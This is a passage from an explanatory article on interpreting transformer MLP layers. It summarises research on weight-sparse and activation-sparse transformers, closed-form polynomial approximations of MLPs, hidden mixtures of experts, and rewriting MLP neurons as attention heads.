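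At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The researchers had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a connection without first choosing a task, whereas the coding circuits described above all came from pruning a model on particular examples.

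The OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. When they changed the quote type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

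These results show that the dense model uses information in the translated directions, but not that it computes this information the way the sparse model does. The sparse model's two neurons may correspond to hundreds in the dense one. Explaining the dense MLP would require identifying the corresponding neurons and showing that they respond to both kinds of mark as the explanation of the sparse model predicts.

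### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their main model has five layers, each with an MLP of 8,192 ReLU neurons. At every token, the MLP keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero, so its output is the sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

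Once we know which eight neurons are active, we can continue the path expansion through the layer. ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged, so an active neuron's output is the sum of the contributions to its input. Treating the set of active neurons as fixed is much like recording a head's attention pattern and treating that as fixed. But this doesn't explain why those eight neurons were selected, which depends on the inputs to all 8,192. Sharkey's objection to ordinary MLPs applies here too, since the general way to find the active neurons is to run the layer.

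The neurons were at least easier to label than those of ordinary dense models. A language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons and used each description to predict which other texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss. For a dense model with equally wide layers, the figure was 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons rather than from the extra width.

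#### The "eat" circuit

The researchers gave the model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which it continues with "eat" with a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their causal effect and searched for a small set that could produce this prediction. They found 11 neurons:

- Neurons in the first layer respond to the tokens "for", "something" and "to".
- Neurons in the first two layers represent a named character and a state related to hunger.
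- Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, and "eat" in particular.

When the researchers kept only the 11 neurons and set the rest to zero, "eat" kept 95% of its original probability. When they removed the 11 neurons instead, it kept 20%, so other neurons can still supply part of the answer. Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

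When the search was repeated on 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability in 14 cases, and the median was 12. Each circuit only has to explain one prediction on one prompt, which is much easier than explaining a task across many sentences. The tests also removed only neurons and left the attention heads intact.

#### What known neurons are useful for

The model's main purpose is to test other methods against units known in advance. A transcoder trained on one MLP layer, with the same number of units as the layer and the same limit of eight active ones, had an error of only 1% of the output's variance. Yet the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest vector in the transcoder was 0.709. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. So a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly without recovering all of its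 neurons, even under these favourable conditions.

Limiting the number of active neurons makes the model larger. It has 8,192 neurons per layer, while a dense model with the same loss has about 1,000. From 35 models of different widths, the researchers estimated that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They suggest that larger language models could be built this way, but all 35 models have five layers and were trained only on children's stories.

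### Approximating an MLP that is already trained

Approximating the MLP avoids retraining the model. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) shows how to calculate the linear or quadratic function that comes closest to a given MLP. A quadratic function has one term for each pair of inputs, so the eigenvector method for bilinear layers also works on it.

The calculation assumes that the layer's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The best linear approximation then replaces each neuron's nonlinear function with a straight line whose slope is the function's average slope, plus a constant. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is positive half the time, its average slope is ½. The quadratic version adds a term for the function's curvature.

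Linear and quadratic approximations of a neuron are less accurate when the neuron is rarely active. For a ReLU neuron whose input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the linear approximation explains 73% of the variance in the output and the quadratic one 97%. If the mean is −2 instead, the neuron is active only about 2% of the time, and the figures fall to 9% and 35%. The method is therefore least accurate for neurons that respond to something rare, and these may be the ones a circuit depends on.

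Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a one-hidden-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. When they removed the linear approximation's four most important directions from the images, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%, so the approximation had found directions that the network uses. But this network isn't a transformer, and the inputs to a language model's MLP may be much less like a Gaussian distribution.

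*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) provides evidence that MLP layers can be approximated by mixtures of experts, which are layers with many small parts of which only a few are active on any token. Boix-Adsera trained such mixtures to replace the middle MLP layers of three language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Each mixture had up to 100,000 experts, each a single neuron. In two of the models, some of the mixtures were as accurate as a smaller ordinary MLP while using an eighth as many active neurons.

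He then repeated the experiment with Gaussian inputs that had the same averages and correlations as the real ones, and the advantage disappeared. Real activations must therefore have further structure that makes a few neurons sufficient. A polynomial calculated for Gaussian inputs can't capture that structure.

Boix-Adsera measured how well the mixtures reproduced the output but didn't study what the experts respond to, so the mixtures don't yet explain what the MLP does. Also, half of the active neurons belonged to a shared part that runs on every token. To use such a mixture in a circuit, one would have to replace the original MLP with it, check that the model still shows the behaviour being studied, and then interpret both the experts and the rule that selects them.

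### Turning neurons into attention heads

Attention-only models were the first that researchers could expand into paths, so one possible approach is to remove the MLP layers. In *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, Huben and Morris (2023) proved that attention heads can replace MLP layers without changing what the model computes, provided that the MLP neurons use SiLU or a scaled version of it. Each neuron becomes one attention head.

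SiLU multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z), and a softmax over two scores, z and 0, gives z a weight of exactly sigmoid(z). Huben and Morris therefore add a special token to the text and let each new head attend only to the current token and this special one. The head gives the current token a weight of sigmoid(z) and copies from it the neuron's output vector multiplied by z, while copying nothing from the special token. If z is 2, the head gives the current token a weight of 0.88 and writes 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 times the output vector, as the neuron would.

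GPT-2 small uses GeLU, which a scaled SiLU matches to within about 0.02. Converting its 36,864 MLP neurons would add one attention head per neuron to the original 144. With the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values, the converted model's logits would be a linear function of the tokens. But those patterns would now include all the sigmoid values, so the nonlinear step that stopped the expansion before would still be unexplained. RelP does the equivalent when it treats the sigmoid in a SiLU neuron as a constant.

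The tables for the new heads wouldn't help either, because they contain only the neuron's own input and output weights. Induction heads were easier to explain because their attention follows a rule you can state in a sentence. For a converted neuron, the corresponding rule describes what activates the neuron, and finding that rule is as hard as before the conversion.
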